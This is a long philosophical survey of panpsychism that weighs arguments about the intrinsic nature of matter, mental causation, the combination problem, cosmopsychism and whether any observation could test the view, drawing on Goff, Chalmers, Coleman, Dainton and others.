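An electron's charge disposes it to repel other electrons. To understand this fully, you need to know what an electron is, but you can learn only that it has a certain charge and mass. Its mass is a disposition to resist acceleration and to attract other things with mass, which raises the same questions again. Russell said that all the things in the world would "merely be each other's washing" if we turned everything into laws about other things.

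A dispositional essentialist can answer that we don't have to understand dispositions one at a time. In a family tree without names, we can still tell everyone apart if no two people have the same pattern of relatives. Similarly, each disposition might be identified by its own place in a network of dispositions. This makes the account circular, but harmlessly so if the network as a whole determines every place in it.

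The answer is reasonable but incomplete, because people fill the places in a family tree, whereas a network of pure dispositions has only places. Chalmers calls views of this kind respectable, but says they "seem to yield a world devoid of substance or qualities". A dispositional essentialist could accept that the world is like that. This is hard to believe, but so is the claim that electrons have experiences. Goff concedes that if dispositional essentialism makes sense, categorical properties look unnecessary. The regress argument gives us some reason to believe in categorical properties, but it doesn't prove that they exist.

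Even if the argument works, it gives no reason to think that the missing nature is experience. It could be something nobody has thought of.

### Our only sample

We learn about most matter through its effects on our senses and instruments. Eddington said that our knowledge of the objects of physics "consists solely of readings of pointers" and similar indicators. Our own brains may be an exception. If dualism is false, some states of the brain are experiences, and we know what those are like because we have them. Goff bases his simplicity argument for panpsychism on this:

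1. Physicists tell us nothing about the intrinsic nature of matter.
2. The intrinsic nature of some matter, the matter in brains, involves consciousness.
3. Without evidence to the contrary, the simplest hypothesis is that other matter has the same general kind of nature.
4. So we have reason to think that the intrinsic nature of all matter involves consciousness.

Goff compares physics to a black-and-white picture that we have to colour in. We know that experience is the colour for brains, and he thinks the simplest choice is to use the same colour for everything else. Scientists also sometimes choose between theories on grounds of simplicity. Goff's example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is Einstein's special theory of relativity, which makes the same predictions as an earlier theory by Hendrik Lorentz. Almost all physicists preferred Einstein's theory because it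 was simpler, even though it meant giving up the common-sense idea of absolute time.

Russell thought we should be completely agnostic about everything in the physical world except its mathematical properties, so he did not draw Goff's conclusion. Eddington went further than Russell, but even he doubted that the hidden nature of things always has "the more specialized attributes of consciousness". Their caution seems sensible, because our only sample of that hidden nature is the brain, which is too unusual an object to support a conclusion about all matter. Goff can reply that one sample is better than none, and that his opponents have no positive suggestion about what else matter might be.

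The encyclopedia lists replies to Goff by Taylor and by the philosopher Barry Dainton. In *The Silence of Physics*, Dainton (2021) questions whether the matter in our brains is typical of matter in general. If everything consisted of one kind of atom, as in the simplest ancient theories, experience in the brain's atoms would mean that there was experience everywhere. But in 1827 the chemist John Dalton listed 36 elements, each with its own kind of indivisible atom, and on his theory carbon could have had experience while gold had none. Physicists now recognise about 17 kinds of fundamental particle. Brains consist of electrons and two kinds of quark, along with the gluons and photons that carry forces between them. The other kinds play no significant part in how brains work. Ordinary matter also makes up only about 5% of the universe, and the rest is dark matter and dark energy, about which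 physicists know very little.

Panpsychists can point out that all known particles exist in space and time, have energy and obey laws. Dainton grants this some force but thinks the differences are just as striking. Two electrons cannot share a quantum state, for example, while any number of photons can. Strawson holds that a thing's intrinsic nature determines how it behaves. If he is right, very different behaviour is evidence of very different natures, and we can learn more about the nature of matter from physics than he believes.

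Strawson has another argument that everything physical has a single nature. He says that matter is a form of energy and that every form of energy can turn into every other. Dainton replies that most physicists don't think of energy as a kind of stuff. Richard Feynman, for instance, described it as a number that comes out the same when we calculate it before and after a change. When an electron meets a positron, both cease to exist and two photons may appear. The photons have no parts that came from the electron, so we can't assume that they inherited its nature.

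Goff avoids the problem about behaviour because he thinks the same kind of nature could go with almost any behaviour. Dainton answers him with a hybrid theory, on which electrons and the common quarks have an intrinsic nature but other particles are pure dispositions. This escapes the regress, because the pure dispositions can affect particles that are more than dispositions. The theory posits fewer intrinsic natures than panpsychism does, but it divides the basic things into two very different sorts. Whether it is simpler depends on which of these one counts, and there seems to be no neutral way to decide. Goff's argument makes panpsychism a reasonable guess, but it isn't strong enough by itself to justify accepting the theory.

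### How a pain could move an arm

Russellian monism also appeals to panpsychists because it promises to let experience cause behaviour without breaking causal closure. When you pull your hand away from a hot pan, they say, the pain is part of what the brain state is in itself, and the brain state moves your arm. The pain is not an extra cause, as it would be for a dualist. A neuroscientist who describes the firing of neurons is describing the same cause by its effects. Every physical event can then have a sufficient physical cause, as long as we count a cause's intrinsic nature as part of that cause.

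Howell (2014), in *The Russellian Monist's Problems with Mental Causation*, argues that this puts experience among the causes without giving it any influence. He asks us to imagine, for simplicity, that the experiences involved are ones of red and green, and he describes three possible worlds:

- In one world, an experience of red underlies negative charge.
- In another, an experience of green underlies negative charge, and the experience of red underlies a different property, spin.
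- In the last, some negatively charged particles have the experience of red and others have the experience of green, but the same laws apply to both.

In the last world, "red" and "green" particles behave identically. Since their experiences differ, their behaviour must depend on something else that they share. Howell concludes that a property such as charge has two separable aspects, one responsible for experience and the other for behaviour. Every physical event has a sufficient cause in virtue of the second aspect, so the first contributes nothing of its own, just as a brick's redness contributes nothing when the brick breaks a window.

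The problem then extends from particles to people. If the feelings of particles make no difference to what happens, a pain made up of those feelings could make a difference only if it had new powers that its parts lack. Such powers would violate causal closure, and the Russellian monist would be no better off than the dualist.

Alter and Coleman (2019), in *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation*, reply that this sort of argument confuses what is possible in the widest sense with what is possible given the actual laws of nature. Howell's three worlds may all be possible in the widest sense, but this does not show what causes what in our world. If chemistry were different, striking a match might never light it, yet striking matches does light them here. Alter and Coleman think that some actual laws link each basic disposition to a particular intrinsic nature. If a law links negative charge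 to the experience of red, a negatively charged particle with the experience of green is impossible under our laws. The brick is a bad comparison, because our laws allow a blue brick to break the window just as well.

This seems to defeat Howell's argument as it stands, but it also weakens a common reason for accepting Russellian monism. Many Russellian monists start from the thought that nothing can just happen to be fragile, because something about the glass must explain why it breaks. If an experience of red makes particles repel each other only because a law connects the two, then nothing about the experience explains the repulsion. Howell asks why we should not leave out the experience and say that particles simply have their dispositions. Alter and Coleman answer that he assumes a property's role must depend on its own features, when it might depend on the laws instead. They are entitled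 to say this, but they then have less reason to insist that dispositions need a further basis. The regress argument can still work, since it requires only that some properties are more than dispositions, not that their further nature explains what they do.

Russellian monists could instead say that the connection between an experience and its effects is necessary, holding in every possible world. Howell admits that his argument might not work against this view. Alter and Coleman add that the necessity must hold in both directions, since otherwise an experience of green could underlie negative charge in some other world. Howell objects that panpsychists reject physicalism because they can conceive of zombies, yet it seems just as easy to conceive of experience without its physical effects. If panpsychists say that this is conceivable but impossible, physicalists can say the same about zombies.

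Alter and Coleman reply that Russellian monists need only claim that there could be zombies if matter had no hidden nature. But they concede that Howell is partly right, because it's unclear why Russellian monists should be entitled to unexplained necessities when physicalists are not. The necessity would be less mysterious if feelings produced their effects because of how they feel, as the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch has argued.

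Dainton points out that this creates a dilemma for panpsychists. If they link experience to behaviour closely enough for it to make a difference, then particles that behave very differently probably have different natures, which weakens the simplicity argument. A looser link preserves that argument but makes it harder to see what experience contributes. Russellian monism is still an improvement on the idea that pain is separate from the brain, but it does not solve the problem of mental causation as neatly as it first appears to.

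### From experience back to matter

Some panpsychists believe that basic reality consists of nothing but experiences. They have to explain the physical world as well as human minds, because everything that physicists describe must somehow come out of experience. Albahari, in *Panpsychism and the Inner-Outer Gap Problem*, gives a name to the distance they have to cross. Aleksiev, in *Missing Entities*, turns it into an argument that works like the hard problem in reverse:

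1. If basic facts consist only of facts about experience, someone who fully understood them could deduce every other fact.
2. We know what experiences essentially are by having them, and what physical structures essentially are through physics.
3. Nobody could deduce the existence of certain physical things from experiences alone.
4. So the basic facts do not consist only of facts about experience.

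Panpsychists can't easily reject the first two steps, because they rely on similar ones when they argue that nobody could deduce experience from physical facts. Aleksiev's main example of a missing thing is spacetime. According to the theory of relativity, the separation between two events depends on both time and distance. If we measure time in minutes, and distance in the number of minutes that light takes to cross it, the formula is:

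separation² = time² − distance²

Two events in the same place ten minutes apart give 10² − 0² = 100. Light takes about eight minutes to reach us from the sun, so its departure and arrival give 8² − 8² = 0. An event on the sun and another on earth three minutes later give 3² − 8² = −55. The result can be positive, zero or negative. Aleksiev says that distances in our experiences, such as the gap between two dots in our field of vision, are only ever positive. If the experiences of basic things are like ours, not even an ideal reasoner could deduce spacetime from them. If they are not like ours, it is hard to see how our experiences could consist of them.

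He finds an even wider gap in some interpretations of quantum theory, because they hold that the universe is fundamentally a state with at least 3 × 10⁸⁰ dimensions, and nobody has an experience remotely like that.

This argument moves too quickly from the structure inside an experience to the structure of a world that contains many experiences. Your toothache and your neighbour's may be fifty feet apart, although neither of you feels the distance. Basic experiences could likewise stand in spacetime relations that none of them includes. But those relations would then be basic too, so experience would not be all there is. Aleksiev directs his argument only at panpsychists who say that everything is experience.

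Goff has considered another way out, in which the basic properties of matter have a hidden non-experiential side as well as an experiential one. Aleksiev replies that the hidden side alone would then explain the physical world, so we might as well be dualists. This is a fair challenge to Goff's claim that the two sides form a single nature. Panpsychists who accept basic spacetime relations seem to give up less. Their theory is less neat, but they can still say that experience is fundamental.

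### Experience without time

Time causes a separate difficulty, which Aleksiev says the philosopher Susan Schneider raised in 2018. Some physicists who try to reconcile gravity with quantum theory think space and time come from something more basic, which is neither spatial nor temporal. Every ordinary experience seems to last for some time, however short. If the basic things are timeless, it is hard to see how they could be experiences.

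Drawing on Albahari's work, Goff has replied that mystics describe experiences of pure oneness beyond space and time. Aleksiev answers that a timeless experience would also need the right structure. The things these physicists posit have a definite and complicated structure, while mystics report something with no distinctions in it. A mystic's experience might also seem timeless but last ten minutes. Schneider's worry depends on theories that physicists have not confirmed, so panpsychists can reasonably wait to see whether those theories succeed.

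Dainton's version relies on special relativity, which is much better established. The faster a clock moves past us, the more slowly it ticks by our measurements. At 99.5% of the speed of light, a clock that normally ticks every second ticks about once every ten seconds. A photon travels at the speed of light, and no time passes along its path. It has no time in which to feel anything, even though it may take thousands of years by our clocks to cross the galaxy. Dainton compares the photon to a person in a machine that stops every physical process for ten minutes. Most panpsychists would agree that the person is not conscious during those minutes.

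Panpsychists could treat photons as ripples in a field that fills the universe, and say that the field has the experience. A field lasts through time, so it doesn't face the same problem. Dainton himself makes a more radical suggestion, that panpsychists could deny that light exists. They could also say that photons have no experience, which Chalmers's definition of panpsychism allows. But they could then no longer appeal to the simplicity of saying that experience is what everything in nature is in itself.

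## Can many small minds, or one vast one, make a human mind?

Even if every electron in your brain has some faint experience, it does not follow that you have any. William James made this point in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), in a passage that most later discussions quote. He argued that if a hundred feelings were packed together as closely as possible, each would remain the feeling it always was, "shut in its own skin" and ignorant of the others. If a consciousness belonging to the whole group then appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling and "a totally new fact". Some curious law might make it appear when the original hundred came together, but nobody could deduce it from them. James also imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However hard each man thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

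The philosopher William Seager named this the combination problem in 1995, and most panpsychists agree that it is the hardest they face. It is worst for micropsychists who say that a human mind consists in the experiences of particles. James's own argument was broader than the famous passage suggests, because he thought that nothing ever combines. He said that water is just the old atoms in a new position, and that its "new properties" are their joint effects on our senses and on other things. Few philosophers now accept this, and if it were true, it would count against molecules as much as minds. The passage has lasted because minds seem to be a special case, since we can easily understand how bricks make a house but not how a hundred minds could make another mind.

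### Subjects, qualities and structure

Chalmers's *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism* divides the problem into three parts. One concerns subjects, the things that have experiences. If each particle in your brain is a subject, it is unclear why there should also be you, a further subject whose rich experience is not that of any one particle.

Another part of the combination problem is explaining the variety of experience. If experiences underlie mass, charge and the few other basic properties in physics, there should be only a few basic kinds of feeling. Yet people smell coffee, hear trumpets, see scarlet and feel itches. It is hard to explain how so few basic kinds could produce such variety, which Chalmers calls the palette problem.

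The remaining part concerns structure. When you look at a garden, your experience has a left and a right, and its oranges are more like its reds than its greens. Your brain is a mass of cells, and nothing in it is laid out like the garden as you see it. If your experience is what your brain is in itself, you would expect the two to have the same structure. The grain problem is a version of this difficulty. A patch of red looks smooth and continuous, but the brain is made of a huge number of separate particles.

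Chalmers argues that panpsychists must solve all of these problems, and that a solution to one may not fit with a solution to another. Most of the debate has been about subjects, because some philosophers think they can prove that subjects never combine.

### Two arguments that subjects cannot sum

In *The Real Combination Problem*, Coleman (2014) defines a combination as a whole in which the ingredients survive, though combining changes them. When two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom form a water molecule, they share electrons, but all three atoms are still there. Coleman asks us to try combining seven tiny subjects in the same way.

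Suppose seven subjects combine. If only one subject remains, at least six points of view have disappeared, and if all seven remain, nothing has united them. Perhaps an eighth subject appears who experiences everything the others do, so that if one of the seven sees only red and another only blue, the eighth sees all the colours at once. Coleman replies that the first point of view is of red and not blue, while the second is of blue and not red. To contain both, the eighth subject would have to see red to the exclusion of blue and blue to the exclusion of red, which is a contradiction.

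This argument treats the absence of blue as part of what the red-seeing subject experiences, which is doubtful. People can't see ultraviolet light, but they don't notice its absence whenever they look around. If the red-seeing subject's experience is just of red, the eighth subject could perhaps have that experience too, along with others. It could not share the red-seeing subject's limits, which Coleman thinks are essential to a point of view. But a whole does not usually share the limits of its parts. A three-kilo brick can be part of a wall that weighs a ton. Points of view may differ from bricks in this respect, but Coleman needs to show that they do, and his talk of "discrete" spheres of experience comes close to assuming it.

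Goff's argument claims less and is harder to escape. He imagines a micro-experiential zombie, which is physically just like you and whose particles have all the experiences that panpsychists attribute to yours. But neither the zombie as a whole nor any large part of it has any experience. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. For any group of subjects, one can conceive of those subjects existing, with their experiences, without any further subject.
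2. So one can conceive of a micro-experiential zombie.
3. If one can conceive of such a zombie, it is possible.
4. If it is possible, the experiences of your particles do not ground yours.
5. So your experience does not consist in the experiences of your particles.

Goff used to illustrate the first step with Lego. He thought one couldn't coherently imagine seven bricks stacked in a column without a tower, but could easily imagine seven subjects, each seeing one colour of the spectrum, without an eighth who sees white. In *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, he withdraws only the claim about the bricks. James's view that nothing combines may be false, but it isn't self-contradictory, so one can conceive of the stacked bricks without the tower.

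Goff now thinks that Lego differs from subjects at the third step. He holds that anything we can conceive of is possible if we completely understand it. We can't know what Lego plastic is made of just by thinking, so being able to imagine the bricks without a tower doesn't prove that this is possible. But when you attend to a pain, Goff says, you know exactly what it is for something to feel that way.

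Panpsychists find this argument awkward because many of them used the original zombie argument against physicalism. They attributed experience to particles to fill the gap that argument revealed, but it seems that a duplicate of you made of conscious particles could also lack a mind. They could reply that such a duplicate is conceivable but impossible, but physicalists can say the same about the original zombies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument from the intrinsic nature of matter is unaffected, since it does not start from the need to explain human minds. However, a panpsychist who relied on that argument alone would still have no explanation of human consciousness.

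Goff's reasoning has one weak point, which is that his principle applies only when we completely understand what we are conceiving of, and nobody has ever had an electron's experience. Chalmers makes a similar remark about a version of the story of Mary, the colour scientist in the black-and-white room, in which she learns not only all of physics but also what it is like to be a quark or a photon. He thinks we know too little about such experiences to say whether she could then work out what it is like to see red. So Goff's argument may fail, but to defend themselves this way, panpsychists would have to admit that they don't know what their basic ingredients are like.

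### Bonding

Goff's own proposed solution is that particles may be related not only by distance and by cause and effect, but also by phenomenal bonding, which makes several subjects into one. If so, people who think they are conceiving of micro-experiential zombies have left out this relation.

Physics leaves room for a bonding relation, because physicists describe the mathematical structure of spatial relations but not their inner nature, just as they describe what mass does but not what it is. Chalmers points out that bonding could underlie distance or causation. He suggests that bonding is co-consciousness, the relation between hearing someone's voice and seeing their face when you experience both together. Gregory Miller argued in 2017 that panpsychists can form a positive concept of bonding in this way, since everyone is familiar with co-consciousness.

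In the familiar cases, though, the two experiences already belong to one person. Coleman (2016), in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, calls phenomenal bonding "a mere black box" and compares being co-conscious to being "co-punched". If two people are co-punched, somebody must have punched them both, and if two experiences are co-conscious, somebody must have them both. Saying that the experiences of two particles become co-conscious therefore means saying that a new subject exists, without explaining how.

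He also objects that the consciousness of the particles contributes nothing to this explanation. Atoms bond because of their properties. Oxygen has a gap in its outer shell of electrons, and hydrogen has an electron that it gives up easily. Nothing we know about subjects suggests that they would bond, and panpsychists bring in the relation only because subjects seem so unsuited to combining. If we may simply posit a relation that makes subjects into a new subject, we could equally posit one that makes a subject out of things without experience. This criticism of the present proposal seems right, though it does not rule out a better account of bonding.

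Panpsychists must also explain where bonding stops. Co-consciousness seems to be transitive, meaning that if A is co-conscious with B, and B with C, then A is co-conscious with C. Every particle has some spatial relation to every other, so if bonding underlies distance and is transitive, all the particles in the universe make up a single giant subject. If it is not transitive, each bonded pair might form its own tiny subject, leaving a vast number of these but none of human size. Panpsychists need a relation that joins the right particles in your head and no others, and no basic relation in physics behaves like that. Chalmers still counts bonding among the more promising ideas, mainly because he knows of no decisive objection to every version of it.

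### Sharing

James assumed that a feeling can belong to only one subject. Luke Roelofs, whose book *Combining Minds* (2019) works out a detailed form of micropsychism, rejects this assumption and holds that a whole can inherit experiences from its parts. If someone scratches the door of your car, your car has a scratch, and it is the same scratch as the one on the door. Similarly, the same experience might belong both to a part of your brain and to you. The whole would then have the feelings of its parts, and no hundred-and-first feeling would be needed.

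This is an attractive answer to Coleman's argument, but it is less effective against Goff's. Chalmers objects that we can conceive of conscious parts forming a whole that has none of their experiences. The rule that wholes inherit their parts' experiences would then have to be a necessary truth that nobody could discover by reasoning, and panpsychists don't let physicalists appeal to truths of that kind. The car example doesn't seem to meet this objection. Nobody can conceive of a scratched door on an unscratched car, because "the car has a scratch" means little more than that some part of it does, but "you are in pain" seems to mean something quite different from "some part of you is in pain".

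Roelofs also has to say which wholes inherit experience from their parts. If they all do, so does a rock, and so does the pair of objects made up of you and your neighbour. Panpsychists can restrict inheritance to parts related in the right way, but then they need to explain why that relation matters. Or they can accept that rocks have experience and play down what this involves. In *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe*, Roelofs describes the consciousness found everywhere as simple, inert and unreflective, and says it is hard to imagine because imagining always involves attention and introspection. On this view, people differ from rocks because their experience is organised in a way that lets them notice and think. The view is coherent, but panpsychists who accept it can no longer reassure critics that rocks are not conscious.

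### Fusion and emergence

Other panpsychists think that smaller minds produce a human mind but do not compose it. According to Seager and the Norwegian philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch, the subjects in your brain fuse and stop existing as separate subjects. In Seager's version, the conscious brain then has no parts, while in Mørch's it still has parts, but they now depend on the whole brain for their existence rather than the reverse. In both versions, the brain no longer contains many separate subjects, so there is no need to explain how they could together be one person.

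Coleman replies that this is emergence under another name. When several gold ingots are melted into one lump, the lump's mass is intelligible because the ingots' masses add up. Several points of view have nothing similar to contribute to a single one. They are separate from one another, and the new subject must lack that separateness. Mørch says that the emergence in her theory is at least partly intelligible, and so better than the brute emergence of experience from matter that has none.

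Chalmers asks what physicists would find when subjects fuse. If experience is what matter is in itself, something physical ought to fuse as well. This does happen in quantum physics when two particles become entangled. Physicists can then describe the state of the pair but cannot give each particle a complete state of its own, so in a sense the pair is now the basic thing. But there seems to be no stable entanglement across a whole brain, and even if there were, its quantum state would have a structure quite unlike that of human experience. Without physical fusion, the new mind is an addition to the physical world, and it is hard to see how it could move the body.

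Gregg Rosenberg and Godehard Brüntrup defend layered emergence, the view that small subjects produce a human mind and continue to exist alongside it. This amounts to accepting James's hundred-and-first feeling and the "curious physical law" that produces it. They don't claim that the small subjects make up the large one, so they have no combination to explain. Nothing wholly new in kind appears either, because experience is producing more experience.

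This view makes your mind a further basic thing in the world, which brings back the dualist's problem of how it could cause anything. Rosenberg answers that it interferes slightly with the particles. The philosopher David Papineau has argued that if brains had such special powers, neuroscientists and cell biologists ought to have seen some sign of them, and they have not. His evidence is not conclusive, because nobody has measured every force in a living brain, but it should worry anyone who became a panpsychist to respect causal closure. Nagel's argument is also less useful to panpsychists of this sort, because one of its premises is that there is no radical emergence. They have to say that emergence is acceptable from experience but not from anything else.

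### Qualities without subjects

Coleman, a panqualityist, thinks that panpsychists should keep the basic qualities and give up the tiny subjects who experience them. He argues that a basic property of matter should help to explain the same property in larger things, as the masses of a table's atoms explain the table's mass. But particles being subjects would not help to explain why you are one, so we have no reason to suppose that they are.

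If there are no small subjects, there are no subjects to sum, but qualities still have to combine. In 2014 Coleman considered this "no problem at all". Red and blue paint make purple, and one can taste what the lemon and the sugar each contribute to lemonade. In 2016 he took the problem more seriously, quoting the Roman poet Lucretius, who observed that a perfumer starts with an odourless oil because any smell of its own would taint the perfume. Similarly, if particles have fixed qualities, these should show up in everything the particles make. It is hard to think of any qualities that could combine into the smell of roses in one arrangement and the blue of the sky in another without spoiling either.

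Panqualityists also have to explain how anyone comes to be aware of a quality. Coleman appeals to the quality's role in the person's thinking, but this does not satisfy Chalmers. He objects that one can conceive of a quality playing any such role without anyone being aware of it, and that this kind of thought persuaded people to reject physicalism. Coleman denies that the objection succeeds. Either way, his position is delicate, because he treats awareness much as a physicalist would while insisting that no physicalist could account for the redness that people are aware of. This division may be right, but it gives up panpsychism's central claim that experience itself is basic.

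### Few colours and the wrong shape

Most of these proposals are about subjects, and they do little to solve the palette problem or the problem of structure. Bonding, for example, could at best let you share the few simple feelings of your particles, but it would not turn those feelings into the smell of coffee.

Some panpsychists reply that we cannot tell how many basic feelings there are. Roelofs points out that people only experience them in enormously complex mixtures and so would not recognise one by itself. Keith Turausky has considered the idea that a single basic quality somehow contains all the others, as white light contains all the colours. Patrick Lewtas instead posits a basic quality for every simple one that humans experience. But physicists need only a few basic properties to explain how matter behaves, so either most of the extra qualities do nothing, or nature has a huge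 hidden variety that happens to look simple to physicists.

Chalmers thinks the mismatch of structure is one of the more powerful arguments against panpsychism. Mass varies along a single scale, so the experience underlying mass should too. If many such experiences are combined in the way that particles make up a brain, the result should have the physical layout of a brain. But our experience when we look at a garden doesn't have that layout.

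The best reply, he believes, is that the brain has more than one kind of structure. The information in its visual system matches what you see, including which shades are alike, even though nothing in the brain is arranged in space like the garden. But it is hard to explain why your experience should follow this information and not the positions of your cells. A dualist can posit a law that makes it do so, but panpsychists who think that human experience consists in simpler experience are not supposed to need extra laws. Goff has suggested that there are experiences corresponding to each kind of structure. Your brain would then contain much more consciousness than yours, including experiences that match the positions of its cells. This would remove the arbitrariness, but it would require believing in experiences inside your head that you know nothing about.

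### Starting from the universe

All these views begin with small things. The American philosopher Jonathan Schaffer has revived an alternative called priority monism, on which facts about large things ground facts about small ones. A table's atoms are as they are because of how the table is, and everything is as it is because of the universe as a whole, the only basic thing. Constitutive cosmopsychists add that the universe is conscious and that its consciousness grounds yours. Itay Shani, Yujin Nagasawa and Khai Wager, and Goff have all developed such views. Most cosmopsychists are drawn to the position because they hope it offers a better answer to the combination problem.

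Goff (2020), in *Cosmopsychism, Micropsychism and the Grounding Relation*, argues for the reversal by asking how one thing can be "nothing over and above" another without being identical to it. He finds two ways. A party illustrates the first. To say there is a party at Jane's is just to say that people are revelling there, and a complete list of what exists in the most basic sense would include the people but not the party. An experience that is part of a larger one illustrates the second. If you are looking at a red curtain and listening to the rain, seeing the curtain is an aspect of your total experience, so it is nothing over and above the whole, but it is fully real.

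Your mind is not an aspect of any particle's mind, so Goff concludes that micropsychists have to say it is nothing over and above particles' minds in the way that a party is nothing over and above people revelling. He finds this unbelievable. Someone who asks whether there is a party wants to know whether people are revelling, but someone who asks what it is like to be Bill does not want to know about anything more basic than Bill's mind. Cosmopsychists can say that Bill's mind is a real aspect of the universe's mind. Goff's argument assumes that there are only these two ways for one thing to be nothing over and above another, and he admits that somebody may find a third. Even so, micropsychists should explain how a human mind could be nothing over and above particles' minds, and they mostly have not.

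Nagasawa and Wager claim a further advantage. They hold that the brain's large-scale structure does not come from its small-scale structure, so they do not have to show how an arrangement of particles could yield the experience of seeing a garden.

### One subject containing many

Cosmopsychists face the reverse of the problem they set out to avoid. They must explain how one cosmic subject can contain both you and your neighbour when neither of you can feel the other's toothache. Philosophers call this the decomposition or decombination problem. Schaffer's monism raises a milder question about how a single basic thing can differ from place to place. One possible answer is that a shirt can be spotted without having been assembled from spots. Miller argued in 2021 that the problem about minds is different, and this seems right, since a spot on a shirt has no point of view.

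In Goff's own example, your experience of the red curtain is an aspect of your total experience, which also includes the sound of the rain. It does not follow that someone inside you sees the curtain but cannot hear the rain. Yet cosmopsychists need such a limited subject. They may well be able to show that the universe's experience includes a feeling exactly like your toothache, but they must also show that somebody feels the toothache without feeling everything else. It seems conceivable that the universe could have all its experiences without any such person. That universe would be a cosmic version of the micro-experiential zombie.

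Coleman has another argument, which he remembers finding in James. You can sincerely wonder what your neighbour is thinking. If both of you are parts of a cosmic subject, that subject feels what your neighbour is thinking, so it cannot sincerely wonder about it. Therefore your wondering is not part of its experience. Cosmopsychists who think the universe has experiences but no thoughts can answer that it has both feelings at once without knowing or wondering anything. Goff can less easily give this answer, because he believes the universe recognises and acts on reasons.

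Goff admits that it is hard to make sense of one subject inside another, but he says that nobody can picture a four-dimensional object either, yet we accept that such objects are coherent. The comparison makes his view look stronger than it is, because mathematicians can prove a great deal about four-dimensional objects, such as that a four-dimensional cube has sixteen corners, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of subjects within subjects. Goff adds that there must be more to a subject than its consciousness, because subjects take up space and have effects, and consciousness alone seems to explain neither. He calls the richer property "consciousness+". If we fully grasped it, we might see how one subject can contain another, but he doubts that we ever will.

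Micropsychists could give the same answer, since the hidden side of consciousness+ might allow small subjects to combine. Chalmers judges the reversed problem to be just as hard as the original, and he seems to be right about subjects. Cosmopsychism has some advantage in how it treats structure and the reality of human minds, but it requires believing in a conscious universe and rejecting the common assumption that small things explain large ones.

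### A problem for everyone?

Mendelovici, in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, argues that anyone with a theory of the mind, panpsychist or not, has to explain how sights and sounds come together in a single experience, and how experiences get their structure and new qualities. Since nobody can do this well, she suggests that everyone is ignorant of some important facts about how mental things combine. If she is right, panpsychists can reasonably say that their problem has a solution they don't yet know.

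Her point is good when applied to qualities and structure but less helpful for subjects, because physicalists and most dualists do not start with billions of subjects in each head. Panpsychists also ask for patience by comparing themselves to Darwin, who published his theory decades before geneticists explained how inheritance works. But Darwin's theory already explained fossils, island species and much else, while panpsychism has not yet had a success of that kind.

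If panpsychists may appeal to unknown facts, so may physicalists. Coleman (2012), in *Mental Chemistry: Combination for Panpsychists*, warns that panpsychism "loses its edge" if it leaves a gap where it promised an explanation. Panpsychists can still say that their gap is narrower, since they have to explain human experience in terms of other experience, while physicalists have to explain it in terms of matter that has none. This favours panpsychism only if simple experiences are a step towards a human mind, and none of the proposals so far has shown that they are.

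## Could any observation count for or against panpsychism?

Panpsychists cannot yet explain how a human mind arises from simpler or larger ones, and on most versions of their view, no experiment could show whether particles have experiences. Russellian monists think that experience is what an electron is in itself, and they accept the equations that physicists use to predict how it moves. So a physicist who fires two electrons at each other should see the same result whether or not electrons feel anything.

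A rule from probability theory shows why this matters. When you compare two theories in the light of an observation, your odds should change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation on panpsychism ÷ chance of the observation on physicalism)

If panpsychism and physicalism make an observation equally likely, it doesn't change the odds between them. The success of particle physics therefore favours neither physicalism nor a form of panpsychism that makes the same physical predictions. Panpsychists answer that human consciousness is itself an observation, which each of us makes from the inside, and that it would be very surprising if physicalism were true. Whether they are right depends on arguments about zombies and emergence, which experiments can't settle.

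In *Panpsychism again?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2021), the biologist Jerry Coyne complains that nobody can test panpsychism and that it violates the known laws of physics. Physicists could look for such a violation, so the two complaints can't both be true of the same theory, though they fit different versions of panpsychism.

### New powers in brains

Some panpsychists believe that your mind is a basic thing in addition to the particles that produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the empirically riskier option, since one would expect a new basic thing to have new effects. For example, a neuron might fire even though the chemical and electrical conditions around it were not enough to cause it.

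Papineau's objection that scientists would have noticed such effects by now rests partly on a history he gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007). In the early seventeenth century, physicists believed that matter moves only when other matter hits it, which meant that minds couldn't move it. Newton's followers allowed forces of many kinds, and some of them posited mental forces alongside gravity and magnetism. In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists accepted that total energy never changes. Mental forces would then have to obey strict laws, but they were still possible, because a mind might store energy and release it, as a spring does. The phrase "nervous energy" is a relic of that idea.

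In *Physical Determinability*, Gibb sets out the two arguments that Papineau gave in 2001 against mental forces of any kind. One is that forces which once seemed special have generally turned out to consist of a few basic physical ones. The other is that physiologists have studied living bodies in great detail without finding any sign of a special force. Papineau concludes that causal closure "has been fully established by over a century of empirical research".

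Failing to find something is good evidence that it doesn't exist only if you would probably have found it if it did. A mental force strong enough to fire neurons by itself should have shown up in research on nerve cells, so Papineau's evidence against such forces is strong. His evidence is weaker against a very slight force that acts only in a whole, waking brain, where nobody can track every cell. Panpsychists can still propose such a force, but the weaker it is, the less it can explain about what people do.

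Quantum physics does not obviously help those who think the mind affects what happens in the brain. They might say that some brain events are matters of chance and that the mind influences which outcome occurs. Papineau replies that physical conditions still fix how likely each outcome is. A mind that made a difference would change those probabilities, and in principle a researcher could detect the change over many trials.

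Gibb, a dualist, finds a gap in Papineau's argument. Even if there is no mental energy, causal closure follows only if a mind would have to add or move energy to affect the body, and if moving energy always requires supplying some. She suggests that mental events are "double preventers", which stop something that would have stopped a physical cause from working. For example, a guard who keeps a saboteur away from a power cable helps keep the lights on without supplying any electricity. But the guard must use some energy to stop the saboteur, and it is hard to see how a non-physical event could hold anything back without doing the same. Still, Gibb is right that Papineau's conclusion depends on assumptions about causation as well as on physiology.

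### What physics leaves for consciousness to do

In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2021) argues that if experience changes how matter behaves, panpsychists must say how the known laws are wrong, and that if it changes nothing, it can't explain why people cry at funerals or argue about consciousness.

Carroll thinks physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, which he calls the Core Theory. Experiments have confirmed this theory for interactions in which particles exchange up to 10¹¹ electronvolts of energy. Chemical reactions in a living body involve less than 10² electronvolts. If the theory failed in brains because of the energies involved, physicists would have to be wrong about its range by a factor of more than a billion.

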